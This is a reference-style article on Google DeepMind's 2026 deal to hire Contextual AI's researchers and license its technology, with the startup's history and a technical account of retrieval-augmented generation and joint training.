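# Google DeepMind's 2026 deal to hire Contextual AI's researchers and license its technology

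## The agreement reported in May 2026

In May 2026 Google DeepMind, the artificial intelligence laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed to hire more than 20 researchers from the startup Contextual AI and license its technology. Contextual AI, of Mountain View, California, makes software that businesses use to build AI systems that answer questions from their own documents. Its co-founder and chief executive, Douwe Kiela, was among those who moved. Alphabet paid between $80 million and $100 million, with sources differing on the amount. It did not buy the company, which continued under an interim chief executive, Jay Chen.

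Nearly everything publicly known about the terms comes from Bloomberg and Reuters. Both published their reports on May 19 and relied on anonymous sources.

Google DeepMind builds Gemini, Google's main family of language models. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. By repeating this prediction, it can write an answer, a summary or computer code. DeepMind started in 2010 as an independent company in London. Google bought it in 2014 and in April 2023 merged it with Google Brain, another of its AI research groups, to form the present laboratory. Hassabis (2023), in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, presented the merger as a way to accelerate the company's progress in AI.

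The people from Contextual AI joined a central part of Google's business, and it had a new head about three months later. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, messages to staff from August 2026, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, said the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users. Hassabis called Google DeepMind "the AI engine room of Google". They also announced that Hassabis was giving up day-to-day management of the unit to become its chair, and that Koray Kavukcuoglu was taking over, reporting to Pichai.

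Kiela is the best known of them. He co-wrote the 2020 paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a method in which a system finds relevant documents and a language model then writes its answer from them. Contextual AI built its business on that method.

### Two figures for one payment

Bloomberg Law's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026) was the first report of the deal. It appeared at 6:09 p.m. UTC and cited "people familiar with the matter", who put the payment at roughly $100 million. Reuters followed with a short item by Babu, who had no separate source yet and credited Bloomberg for the figure. A later Reuters report by Babu and Cai, *Google DeepMind hires staff from Contextual AI in licensing deal, source says*, replaced that figure with a range of $80 million to $90 million, citing one source.

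| | Bloomberg Law | Babu, first Reuters version | Babu and Cai, later Reuters version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Several unnamed people | Bloomberg's story | One unnamed person |
| Payment to Contextual AI | Roughly $100 million | About $100 million | $80–90 million |
| State of the payment | "has agreed to pay" | "has agreed to pay" | "paid" |
| People moving | More than 20 researchers, including Kiela | The same | The same |

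The early Reuters version is still online, which is why both numbers appear under Reuters' name. The $100 million in that version repeats Bloomberg's figure, so it doesn't independently confirm it. MT Newswires' *Market Chatter* (2026), published the next morning, likewise repeats the lower range from Reuters and doesn't independently confirm it.

Bloomberg had more than one source for its figure of roughly $100 million. Reuters had also printed $100 million, but its reporters then replaced it with a lower, narrower range, which looks more like a deliberate correction than a loose estimate. "Roughly $100 million" might cover $90 million, but $80 million is a stretch. The sources may have been counting different things, such as the license fee alone in one case and the fee plus some other cost in the other, but that is a guess, since neither news organization gave a breakdown. Nobody has publicly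 reconciled the two figures, including Google, Contextual AI and the company's co-founders, Kiela and Amanpreet Singh. The safest statement is that Alphabet paid, or agreed to pay, between $80 million and about $100 million.

The difference is trivial for Alphabet but could matter a good deal to Contextual AI's investors, who had put about $100 million into the company over two funding rounds. The higher figure would roughly match that amount, while the bottom of the Reuters range would be about $20 million less.

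The reports are also unclear about timing. Babu wrote that DeepMind had "finalized" a deal but, three paragraphs later, called it a "potential agreement". In the later version, the money had apparently already been paid, but MT Newswires, working from that version, described the payment as still to come. None of these reports gives a signing date. The deal became public on May 19, but the parties may have settled it earlier.

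Google did not immediately respond to Reuters' first request for comment, and had declined to comment by the later version of the story. Contextual AI did not immediately respond to either request. Google said a little more in July 2025, when it hired the leaders of the coding startup Windsurf. It issued a statement about the hires and said it was taking no stake in the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025).

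There is little doubt that Kiela himself moved to Google DeepMind. AI Engineer's *Douwe Kiela*, a speaker profile from a conference organizer, lists him as a Google DeepMind researcher and the former chief executive of Contextual AI. The profile does not mention the money or the license.

### How this differs from buying the company

Google acquired DeepMind in the ordinary way in 2014, by buying the company itself. It paid between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports, and DeepMind became a subsidiary. In such a purchase, the buyer gets control of everything the company has, including its technology, its contracts with customers and staff, and its debts and legal troubles. The buyer doesn't need a separate license for the technology because it owns the company that holds it.

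A license-and-hire deal gives a large company some of the benefits of acquiring a startup without buying it. The large company offers jobs to particular people at the startup, usually the founders and senior researchers, and pays to license the startup's technology. The startup, called "the remaining company" in this reference, still exists afterwards with whatever staff, customers and cash it has left.

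The press has called the arrangement an "acquihire" and a "reverse acquihire", among other names. Babu and Cai use "acquihire" for deals in which big technology companies pay large sums for startups' talent and technology "without formally acquiring them". The word is slightly confusing because it has an older meaning, buying a small company mainly for its employees. Alphabet did not buy Contextual AI, so "license-and-hire deal" is a more exact term.

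Babu and Cai note that in the United States, a deal of this kind does not require the antitrust review that buying a controlling stake would.

A license is permission to use something that somebody else owns. An exclusive license prevents the owner from licensing the technology to anyone else for the uses the contract covers, and often from using it in those ways itself. If such a license is broad enough and lasts long enough, it comes close to a sale, even though the owner's name stays on the patents and the copyright.

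A non-exclusive license leaves the owner free to keep using the technology and to license it to others. If Alphabet's license from Contextual AI is non-exclusive, Contextual AI could keep selling the same software to its existing customers and could grant the same rights to Microsoft or OpenAI without Alphabet's consent. A rival could not get the team that went to DeepMind from the remaining company, so a non-exclusive license may be enough for a buyer that mainly wants the team.

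Google later discussed a similar combination of hiring and licensing with Mechanize, a San Francisco startup of about 35 people that trains AI systems to write software. Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up*, relays a Business Insider report of a deal worth more than $1.5 billion and describes it as "narrower than an acquisition". Google would hire some of the staff and take a non-exclusive license. When Dina wrote in August 2026, the two sides were still negotiating and the terms could change.

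### Terms that remain undisclosed

The Mechanize report also specifies the type of license and the work the recruits would do, both of which are missing from the coverage of Contextual AI.

In their Reuters story, Babu and Cai describe Google's license from Windsurf and its 2024 license from the chatbot maker Character.AI as non-exclusive, but they do not use the word for Contextual AI. Their source may not have known or said whether the license was exclusive, or the reporters may have seen no need to specify. A non-exclusive license is still more likely, because Google took one in both earlier deals and the remaining company would have little to sell if it could no longer use its own software. This is an inference, however, and no one with knowledge of the contract has confirmed it publicly.

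The scope of the license is also unclear, because the reports refer only to Contextual AI's "technology". According to AI Engineer, the company made its platform generally available in January 2025 and introduced another product, Agent Composer, in January 2026. It had also released its own language model. Alphabet may have licensed all of this or a small part of it. The license's value to Google could also vary greatly with the rights it grants. A patent license would protect Google from being sued over methods that its new employees already know how to build, whereas a license that included source code and trained models would give Google's engineers working software from the first day. Either would fit the wording of the reports.

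It is also unknown how long the license lasts and whether it covers improvements that Contextual AI makes after the researchers have left. Nobody has said whether Alphabet took a minority stake in the company. Nothing in the reports suggests that it did, but Google has not publicly ruled it out, whereas it did so for Windsurf.

Babu and Cai name only one recruit, Kiela, and do not mention Singh. The only count available is "more than 20". The group's intended work at Google DeepMind is also unreported. Given Kiela's record, the obvious guess is connecting Gemini to outside documents, but the recruits could be in any part of a broad unit. According to Pichai and Hassabis, its head oversees the development of the Gemini models, frontier research, and the teams for the Gemini app and for developers.

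The most important missing number may be how much of the payment was for the software and how much was for hiring the chief executive and a large group of researchers without a dispute with the company. The contract may not separate the two. If it calls the whole sum a license fee, the fee shows what Alphabet was willing to pay for the package but very little about what the technology would have sold for by itself. Dividing $80 million to $100 million by 20 researchers gives $4 million to $5 million each, and somewhat less if the group was larger. In both accounts, however, the money went to Contextual AI, and what Google agreed to pay the researchers themselves has not been reported.

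## Contextual AI from its founding to the deal

Douwe Kiela and Amanpreet Singh, who founded Contextual AI in 2023, met in 2016 at Facebook AI Research (FAIR), the research laboratory of the company now called Meta. They met through work on hateful memes, according to *Bringing Context to Enterprise AI* by Bain Capital Ventures, which led their first funding round. Such memes are hard for software to detect because an innocent picture and an innocent caption can be hateful together. The two built a system that analyzed text, images and video in combination, and they also worked on the problems of illegal sales and misinformation.

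RAG came out of FAIR in 2020, in a paper with 12 authors, though the company and its investors have tended to present it as Kiela's achievement. *From RAG to Richness*, a 2024 blog post by NVIDIA, another investor, mistakenly credits both founders with RAG. Singh was not an author of the paper.

Both moved in early 2022 to Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large public collection of AI models, where Kiela was head of research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Kiela recalled in Cerebral Valley's interview *Build specialized RAG agents with Contextual AI* (2025) that people were excited by the technology but frustrated that it wasn't ready for serious use. The founders expected RAG to be a large part of the solution and thought they could improve on the 2020 version.

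Bain Capital Ventures agreed to lead a $20 million seed round (a startup's first substantial funding) within days of meeting the founders. Greycroft, Lightspeed and SV Angel also invested. *Leading Contextual AI's Series A* (Vu, 2024) dates the financing to April 2023, although the company did not announce it until June 7. By then it had about a dozen people, working from Bain's AI incubator in Palo Alto, and it said several Fortune 500 companies were discussing pilots.

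In *Announcing our $20m seed round*, Contextual AI's founders, Kiela and Singh, listed the problems that kept businesses from relying on language models. The models made things up, their knowledge stopped at a fixed date, and nobody could cleanly remove or correct a fact inside them. Using one also usually meant sending private data to another company's servers. The founders proposed a smaller model that worked with a customer's own documents and did not need to know about Shakespeare or quantum physics. They called this "artificial specialized intelligence".

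### The $80 million Series A

On August 1, 2024, Contextual AI announced an $80 million Series A led by Greycroft, whose partner Marcie Vu joined the board. Bain Capital Ventures and Lightspeed invested again. The new investors included Bezos Expeditions, which invests Jeff Bezos's money, and the venture arms of Nvidia, HSBC and Snowflake.

Those last three were strategic investors, meaning they had a business interest in the startup as well as a financial one. Contextual AI trained its retrievers on Nvidia's chips. Snowflake, which sells systems for storing and analyzing business data, said it wanted its customers to benefit from the startup's product. HSBC, the British bank, planned to use the software itself.

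PitchBook, which collects data on private companies, estimated Contextual AI's valuation at $609 million. Contextual AI declined to confirm a valuation. If the estimate includes the $80 million raised in the Series A, investors in that round bought about 13 percent of the company.

The company had just over 50 employees by then, according to Vu, and told NVIDIA it planned to double in size by the end of the year. A later, undated count of 95 employees suggests that it came close at some point.

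### What customers bought

Contextual AI sold a software platform on which a business could build an assistant for its own specialists. The business connected its documents and databases, and the assistant used them to answer questions, with citations. Kiela targeted engineers, investment researchers and other experts whose questions had no simple answer and whose mistakes were expensive. He told Cerebral Valley that competitors were probably good enough for easier cases, such as a chatbot that told employees who ran their pension plan.

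Customers could run the platform on Contextual AI's servers, in a private part of their own cloud account, or on their own machines. The last option mattered most to regulated firms and those with confidential information, because their documents could stay on site.

Larger customers signed contracts for a set amount of use and paid extra if they went over it. The listing on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's store for business software, measures use in tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. The count covers every stage, from reading the documents to evaluating the answers. By January 2026, the company also offered a self-service version that started at $50 a month, VentureBeat reported.

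The chip designer Qualcomm is Contextual AI's best-documented customer. In 2024 it signed a multi-year contract for its customer engineering team, which helps other manufacturers solve technical problems with Qualcomm's products. The information the team needed was in tens of thousands of technical documents spread over several business units. Contextual AI said that Qualcomm's first prototypes had stalled at an accuracy too low for real use, and that its own system did substantially better. In August 2024 the company described deployment as still to come, and by January 2025 it said the team was using the system in production.

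There is less evidence about HSBC. When the bank's venture arm invested, Contextual AI said that HSBC planned to use the software to find and combine market outlooks, financial news and internal operating documents. Vu, writing the same day, described HSBC as already using it for investment research in retail and private banking. The company's more cautious account is probably the more accurate. In January 2025 Contextual AI (2025) named HSBC among the companies that relied on its platform, but didn't say how many people there used it or for what. HSBC was also a shareholder by then, so its praise for the product is weaker evidence than an outside customer's would be.

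### From the general release to Agent Composer

The company opened its platform to businesses generally on January 15, 2025, about 19 months after announcing itself. Until then, only selected customers could get it. Kiela told Cerebral Valley that the company had started more slowly than some competitors because it trained its own language models instead of relying on OpenAI's. He saw this as an investment that would let the company turn research into products faster later.

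With the release, the company also began calling its product a platform for "specialized RAG agents". An agent, in Kiela's sense, works out what information a question needs, looks in several places, considers what it has found and searches again if something is missing.

Andy Thurai, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE in *Contextual AI launches RAG 2.0 platform* (2025) that businesses had widely deployed agents for low-value tasks but were still nervous about using them for important ones, because they did not trust the agents' accuracy. This distrust was a serious problem for Contextual AI, which had chosen to focus on important tasks.

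Agent Composer followed in late January 2026. It let customers build agents that used several tools to carry out a sequence of steps. An agent could, for example, read a machine's logs, compare them with the design documents and write a report on the likely fault. Users could start from a ready-made agent, describe the job in ordinary language, or arrange the steps on a visual canvas. Some steps could follow fixed rules and others could be left to a model, so a manufacturer could make a compliance check run the same way every time and still let the agent explore possible causes of a failure.

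The company reported large time savings for early users. One manufacturer cut the time to find the cause of a fault from eight hours to 20 minutes, and a maker of test equipment produced test code in minutes instead of days. Kiela told VentureBeat that the figures came from customers' own before-and-after comparisons. They are best read as reports from satisfied customers, since they include no information about failed projects or the time people spent checking the output. Kiela's *Introducing Agent Composer* also lists hour-by-hour savings for a rocket engineer, who appears to be an illustration rather than a customer.

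By then the company was concentrating on engineering. At the launch, Contextual AI (2026) named Qualcomm, Nvidia, the chip-testing company Advantest and the logistics company ShipBob as customers. It did not name HSBC, perhaps only because a bank did not suit an announcement about rockets and semiconductors. Advantest gave the most specific endorsement, saying that multiple teams and some of its customers used the technology.

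### Two theses and a general-purpose laboratory

In its Series A announcement, Contextual AI summed up its approach in two slogans. The first was "systems over models". A language model is one part of a larger system that also has to read files, search them and check the result. The company argued that a well-designed system with a modest model would outperform a badly designed one with an excellent model.

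The second was "specialization over AGI." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI built to handle almost any request. The company considered such AI essentially a consumer product, because its makers can't know what a user will ask. A business knows what it wants from a particular tool, so a system built for that purpose should serve it better.

The first thesis gradually changed the company. In 2023 it set out to build "the next generation of language models". By 2026 Agent Composer could run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as Contextual AI's own, and Kiela was telling VentureBeat that "the model is almost commoditized at this point". He thought context, meaning access to a company's own documents and accumulated knowledge, was still scarce. He was still making that case as chief executive in an episode of S&P Global's *Next in Tech* on March 3, 2026.

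About eleven weeks later, news broke that Kiela was joining a laboratory whose main product is a general model. The move is fairly consistent with the first thesis. Gemini also has to work with outside documents, and someone who thinks the surrounding system matters most could reasonably want to build it around a leading model. The move is harder to reconcile with the second thesis, since Kiela had told Cerebral Valley in January 2025 that specialization would remain critical "for a long time". He may have changed his mind, or he may still believe this about business software and have wanted to work on something else.

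The deal conflicts most sharply with a passage in the seed announcement about who controls language models. The founders wrote that it was "very dangerous" to leave the models "only in the hands of a few incumbent big tech corporations", and that there should be more players. The deal moved researchers from one of the smaller players to one of the largest incumbents. The startup's survival makes the conflict less sharp, but it no longer has the chief executive who co-wrote that warning.

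### Why the company made the deal

Neither Google nor Contextual AI has publicly given a reason for the deal, and Babu and Cai do not report one. The evidence about the company's last two years is incomplete.

Contextual AI did not publish its revenue, but some of its competitors were growing fast. *Glean hits $200 million ARR, up from $100 million nine months back* (Garfinkle, 2025) reported that Glean, which sells search and AI assistants for companies' internal information, had doubled its annual recurring revenue in nine months to reach $200 million by December 2025, and that its last valuation was $7.2 billion. Cohere, a Canadian model maker that Kiela had named as a rival in retrieval, had annualized revenue of $100 million when *The Startups Hoping to Unseat Scale AI* (Palazzolo and Muppidi) reported that it was in talks to raise up to $500 million. Businesses were clearly paying for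 this kind of software, and Contextual AI faced rivals with much more money, but these figures don't show how well its own sales were going.

Contextual AI also competed with its customers' own engineers. The objection Kiela heard most often was "we'll build it ourselves". He told VentureBeat that many customers had tried and were still repairing their search systems 12 to 18 months later. The large cloud providers were selling tools for the same job. If models were becoming interchangeable and the value lay in connecting them to documents, the companies that made the models had good reason to enter that business as well.

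Contextual AI announced no funding round in the 21 months between the Series A and the deal. There are no public reports that it tried and failed to raise one, was short of cash, or had cut staff. It may have had plenty of money left, or been looking for a buyer.

Contextual AI was a Google Cloud customer before the deal, which gave Google a chance to get to know the company. It had trained its retrievers on Nvidia chips in Google's data centers, and *Contextual AI*, a Google Cloud case study, describes how it adapted Meta's Llama models on Vertex AI, Google's service for building and running AI models. Many AI startups are cloud customers, however, so this doesn't show that the deal grew out of that relationship.

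The change of leadership may have come before the reports of May 19. Neo4j's *Emil Eifrem at HumanX 2026*, the database company's page about a conference talk, appears to predate those reports and calls Jay Chen, who had joined Contextual AI as vice president of marketing, its interim chief executive. If the page kept its original wording, Kiela had given up the post between early March and mid-May, and the parties had probably been talking for a while.

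Alphabet's payment was between 13 and 16 percent of PitchBook's 2024 estimate of Contextual AI's value, but it did not buy the company. The shareholders still owned a business with a product and customers. Either a company in trouble or a healthy one whose founder wanted to return to research might have accepted such a deal, so the size of the payment doesn't show which Contextual AI was.

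## How retrieval-augmented generation works and what joint training adds

A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. This makes its knowledge hard to inspect and update. Lewis, Perez and colleagues, with Kiela as the last listed author, addressed both problems in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) by connecting a model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia. Their system has a retriever, which finds the passages most relevant to a question, and a generator, a language model that writes the answer from those passages.

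The researchers also trained the search and answer-writing parts together, using errors in the answers to improve both. Contextual AI later based its main technical claim on this joint training.

### From a question to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, the system splits every document into short passages. A neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the system stores the vectors in an index. Passages on similar subjects end up with similar vectors.

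When a question arrives, a second encoder turns it into a vector of the same length. The system multiplies this vector by a passage's vector, number by number, and adds up the results. A higher total, called the inner product, means a better match. The system keeps the k passages with the highest totals, where k was 5 or 10 during training. An exact search through millions of passages would be slow, so Lewis and colleagues used a faster, approximate search.

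The system then converts the k scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides the result by the sum for all k passages. The generator reads the question together with one passage at a time and assigns a probability to an answer. The overall probability of that answer is:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y is the answer and z is a passage. The retriever supplies p(z | x), the probability of the passage given the question, and the generator supplies p(y | x, z), the probability of the answer given the question and that passage. The formula is an approximation because it sums over only the k passages and ignores the rest of the collection.

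Suppose someone asks what year Google bought DeepMind, and the retriever returns two passages. Passage A describes the purchase. Passage B describes the 2016 match in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and it gets the higher score because it mentions Google and DeepMind more often. The numbers below are invented.

| | Passage A (the purchase) | Passage B (the Go match) |
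|---|---|---|
| Inner product with the question | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Retrieval probability | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probability of "2014" given the passage | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| The two probabilities multiplied | 0.36 | 0.06 |

The probability of "2014" is 0.36 + 0.06, or 0.42. The generator does well when given the right passage, but the retriever ranks the wrong one higher.

### How the answer corrects the search

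People supply questions and correct answers for training, but they don't have to mark which passage contains the answer. Training adjusts the parameters to make the correct answer more probable, and the formula determines how much credit each passage gets.

Passage A contributed 0.36 of the total 0.42, or about 86 percent, although the retriever had given it only 40 percent of the probability. Training raises A's score in proportion to the difference, 0.46. Passage B contributed 14 percent after receiving 60 percent, so training lowers its score by the same amount. With a step size of one, A's score rises to 1.46 and B's falls to 0.94. The retrieval probabilities become 0.63 for A and 0.37 for B, which raises the probability of "2014" from 0.42 to 0.60 before the generator changes.

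Real training takes far smaller steps over many thousands of questions. It changes the question encoder's parameters instead of changing the scores directly, so more useful passages also score higher for similar questions. It updates the generator's parameters at the same time.

A passage outside the top k gets no training signal, even if it would have been useful, so the retriever has to be reasonably good from the start. Lewis and colleagues started with a retriever already trained on questions whose relevant passages were known. Even so, in early experiments on tasks such as story writing, the retriever sometimes collapsed and returned the same documents for every input, and the generator learned to ignore them.

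### One passage per answer or one per word

The formula above describes the version called RAG-Sequence, which assumes that a single passage accounts for the whole answer. RAG-Token combines the passages afresh for every token that the generator produces:

p(y | x) ≈ Π Σ p(z | x) × p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

The symbol Π means multiplying the results for all the tokens, and yᵢ is the token at position i. The two versions give the same result for a one-token answer.

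RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token differ when an answer draws on several passages. Suppose the correct answer is "London 2010", treated here as two tokens. One passage gives only the city and the other only the year, and each has a retrieval probability of 0.5. The generator assigns a probability of 0.9 to the detail in the passage it is reading and 0.1 to the missing one. Under RAG-Sequence, either passage gives the full answer a probability of 0.9 × 0.1, so the average is 0.09. Under RAG-Token, each token has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.5, so the full answer has a probability of 0.25.

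Lewis and colleagues found that when RAG-Token wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, it relied on one passage for the title *The Sun Also Rises* and another for *A Farewell to Arms*. RAG-Token was better than RAG-Sequence at writing such clues but slightly behind it on most of the question-answering tests.

### The results in 2020

Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Their generator was BART, a language model with about 400 million parameters. They trained the generator and the question encoder together but kept the passage encoder and the index frozen, because any change to that encoder would have made all 21 million stored vectors out of date.

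On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with short answers, RAG-Sequence gave exactly the expected answer 44.5 percent of the time. DPR, the earlier system from which RAG took its retriever, copied its answers from the passages and scored 41.5 percent. T5 had no access to documents and scored 34.5 percent, even with 11 billion parameters compared with about 626 million in the whole RAG system. RAG also set records on two smaller sets of questions, but DPR scored slightly higher on the standard version of TriviaQA, 57.9 percent to 56.8.

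Replacing the index updated the system's knowledge without retraining. In a test on 82 world leadership posts that changed hands between 2016 and 2018, RAG correctly named 70 percent of the 2016 leaders with a 2016 index and 68 percent of the 2018 leaders with a 2018 index. With the wrong year's index, it named at most 12 percent correctly.

One experiment measured the effect of training the retriever. RAG-Sequence scored 41.2 percent on a development set from Natural Questions when only the generator was trained, and 44.0 percent when both were trained. The gain was 3.7 points on TriviaQA and less than one point on CuratedTrec, one of the smaller sets.

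Kiela gave this result more weight in a 2025 podcast interview, Madrona's *RAG Inventor Talks Agents, Grounded AI, and Enterprise Impact*. He recalled a frozen baseline with no training at all, and said it didn't really work, or at least could have done much better with training. In the paper, however, that baseline's generator was trained, and the baseline scored within three points of the full system on Natural Questions.

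### RAG 2.0

Kiela and his co-authors had released the code for the 2020 system. The technology Contextual AI could license to Alphabet was what it built later. The company called its approach RAG 2.0, which debuted in 2024, according to SiliconANGLE.

By then, most businesses built RAG systems from parts that had never been trained together. A typical system combined an off-the-shelf encoder, a vector database and an outside supplier's language model, connected by prompts. Contextual AI's *Introducing RAG 2.0* called the result a "Frankenstein's monster" whose parts worked individually but poorly together. Search errors passed straight into the answer, and no part of the system was updated to correct them.

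Contextual AI said it pretrained, fine-tuned and aligned all the components as a single system. Pretraining is the first, broad stage of training on a large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training with examples of the intended task, and alignment adjusts the system to people's judgments about which answers are better. RAG 2.0 carried the training signal through both the generator and the retriever, as in the worked example. Lewis and colleagues had done this only for fine-tuning and had suggested joint pretraining from scratch as future work.

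It is unclear how far Contextual AI went in that direction. In a June 2025 episode of O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, Kiela said the company had started from open-source language models and trained them to stick to the supplied documents. The pretraining therefore probably continued from somebody else's model, at least for the generator. The 2024 announcement gives no model sizes, training data or costs.

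Contextual AI compared its jointly trained models with frozen RAG systems built on GPT-4 and on Mixtral, an open model. One version of the baseline received a question and the retrieved passages with no examples. A stronger version had worked examples in its instructions, carefully divided documents and prompts that the company's staff had refined by hand. The tests covered:

- short factual questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA
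- faithfulness to the evidence, on HaluEvalQA and TruthfulQA, where the company could not test GPT-4 directly because it lacked access to the model's internal probabilities
- recent events, on FreshQA
- questions about financial documents, on FinanceBench, which stood in for confidential customer data

The company reported, with charts of the scores, that its models beat the strongest baselines on all of these by "a large margin". It reported still larger gains on customers' own data.

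Contextual AI ran these tests itself and chose the baselines. The bigger weakness is that its own models had been trained for RAG and the competing systems had not. To show that the gains came from training the parts together, the company would have needed another baseline in which the same retriever and generator were tuned separately. Without one, the results support only the conclusion that a tuned system beats an untuned one.

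### Outside tests of joint training

In *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025) at the bank Capital One compared the two strategies on a small scale. They built four RAG systems by pairing each of two small encoders with each of two generators, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each system retrieved five passages from a Wikipedia collection of 29.9 million.

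They tuned these systems in several ways. In independent fine-tuning, the retriever learned from questions with labeled passages, and the generator learned separately to answer from retrieved text. Joint fine-tuning used the two methods from 2020, which need no passage labels. A two-phase version used the same training signal but tuned the generator first, with the retriever frozen, and then tuned the retriever with the generator frozen.

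The table gives averages over the four systems. An exact match is an answer identical to the expected one, and recall is the share of relevant passages that appeared among the five retrieved.

| Fine-tuning | HotpotQA exact match (%) | HotpotQA recall (%) | Hours | PopQA exact match (%) | PopQA recall (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 19.1 | 0 | 12.6 | 17.4 | 0 |
| Generator only | 28.4 | 19.1 | 23.8 | 32.1 | 17.4 | 2.9 |
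| Independent | 29.3 | 21.4 | 27.4 | 40.6 | 30.8 | 3.2 |
| Joint, RAG-Sequence | 29.1 | 24.0 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 32.8 | 7.9 |
| Joint, RAG-Token | 29.5 | 24.3 | 49.3 | 41.6 | 33.1 | 8.0 |
| Two-phase | 30.0 | 25.1 | 61.0 | 41.0 | 33.3 | 9.4 |

Fine-tuning greatly improved the answers, but tuning the parts together added little. Independent fine-tuning nearly tripled the exact-match score on HotpotQA, and joint training scored within 0.2 points of that. On PopQA, joint training was ahead by a point at most. Joint training helped the system find more of the relevant passages, but this barely improved the answers. It also took about 1.8 times as long as independent fine-tuning on HotpotQA and 2.5 times as long on PopQA.

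Unlike independent tuning of the retriever, joint training doesn't require somebody to mark the right passage for each question, a practical advantage that the scores don't measure. A business with thousands of private manuals is unlikely to have such labels, and getting engineers to produce them could cost far more than the extra hours of computing for joint training. Lawton and colleagues recommend independent tuning where labels exist and joint or two-phase tuning where they don't.

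Their experiment falls well short of Contextual AI's full recipe. It covers only fine-tuning, with no joint pretraining or alignment. The researchers trained each model for one pass through the data, updated only a small set of added parameters in the generators, and kept the passage vectors frozen. The systems had no reranker, a model that reorders the retrieved passages before they reach the generator. The researchers took the joint method's learning rates, which set the size of the training steps, from the two-phase experiments. A learning-rate search designed for joint training might have improved its result, although larger training batches might have improved the independent method too.

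*Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides further support for joint training. Its method adds a second retriever that sees both the question and the correct answer during training. This retriever proposes passages, and the system accepts or rejects them according to how well they account for the answer. The accepted passages then serve as labels for training the ordinary retriever.

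On MS MARCO, a set of web search questions, the untuned retriever put the relevant passage in its top ten results 36.8 percent of the time. The 2020 training method raised this to 68.7 percent and the new one to 71.3 percent. The accuracy of the final answers changed less. On Natural Questions, exact matches rose from 50.5 percent with the 2020 method to 51.1 percent with the new one. Cao and colleagues did not test a system with separately tuned parts, so their results show that joint training can greatly improve a retriever but not that it works better than tuning the parts separately.

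They also tried training the passage encoder, which Lewis and colleagues had left frozen. On a collection of 68,000 passages, this raised the share of questions for which the right passage ranked first from 40.4 to 49.4 percent. Rebuilding the index took less than two minutes each time. With 24 million Wikipedia passages, it took six hours, and doing it every 100 steps would have added about 1,200 hours to a single experiment. A company could do this much more easily for one department's manuals than for its whole archive.

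These results suggest that Contextual AI's advice to train a RAG system for RAG is sound. There is much less evidence for the stronger claim that the parts must learn together. The company may have gained more from joint pretraining and alignment than either group measured, but its published tests can't separate that gain from the effect of ordinary tuning.

Contextual AI's later products also made full joint training harder. Customers could choose an outside company's model as the generator, and the training signal can't pass through a model whose parameters are private. Kiela told O'Reilly that Contextual AI's own generator often worked better than one a customer brought.

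### Long context windows

A context window is the amount of text a language model can take in at once. Early versions of GPT-4 accepted at most about 32,000 tokens, so anyone with a large collection of documents had to select passages first. By mid-2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 accepted up to 1.05 million tokens, so a user could give it several long manuals in full and skip the retriever.

Contextual AI had anticipated this challenge in 2024 by testing its system on collections of up to 2 million tokens. It reported that the system was more accurate than long-context models and used much less computing power. But the only such model it named was GPT-4 Turbo, which it tested only up to 32,000 tokens, so it did not compare the two on larger collections.

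After Meta advertised a 10-million-token context window in 2025, Kiela replied in *RAG is dead, long live RAG!* that a company's documents would still not fit. He also argued that models become less accurate well before their windows are full, and that reading everything for each question is slow and expensive, which he compared to rereading a whole textbook to answer a simple question. He still saw a use for long windows, and told O'Reilly that the best approach was probably to retrieve as much relevant material as possible and put it all into a long window.

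Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026), most of them at Miami University in Ohio, tested several of these points in *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*. They put 162 safety questions about a milling machine, a lathe and a robot arm to two small versions of GPT-5.4, giving the models either all three manuals in the context window or only retrieved passages.

Kiela was right about the cost. Loading the manuals used about 248,000 input tokens per question, compared with 8,400 for the better of the two retrieval methods, and cost 26 times as much. But the long-context answers were more accurate, at 73.1 percent correct compared with 65.4, and speed did not differ significantly.

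At the study's prices, 10,000 questions would cost about $1,180 with the full manuals and $45 with retrieval. Using the full manuals would give about 770 more correct answers, at an extra cost of roughly $1.50 for each one. The specialists Contextual AI had in mind might be willing to pay that. But the comparison applies only to collections that fit in the model's context window, and Qualcomm's tens of thousands of documents would not fit.

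Combining retrieval with a long-context model can keep most of the long-context model's accuracy for much less money. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) describes a system that tries retrieval first and passes only the harder questions to a long-context model. On a benchmark of long documents, it passed on 18.2 percent of questions and scored 56.9 percent, compared with 58.4 percent for long context alone and 41.2 percent for simple RAG. The average cost fell by 70.7 percent, from about 8.2 cents to 2.4 cents a question. Kiela recommended a similar combination. RAG was still the dominant way to connect language models to outside knowledge in October 2026, according to *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026).

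### Models that search for themselves

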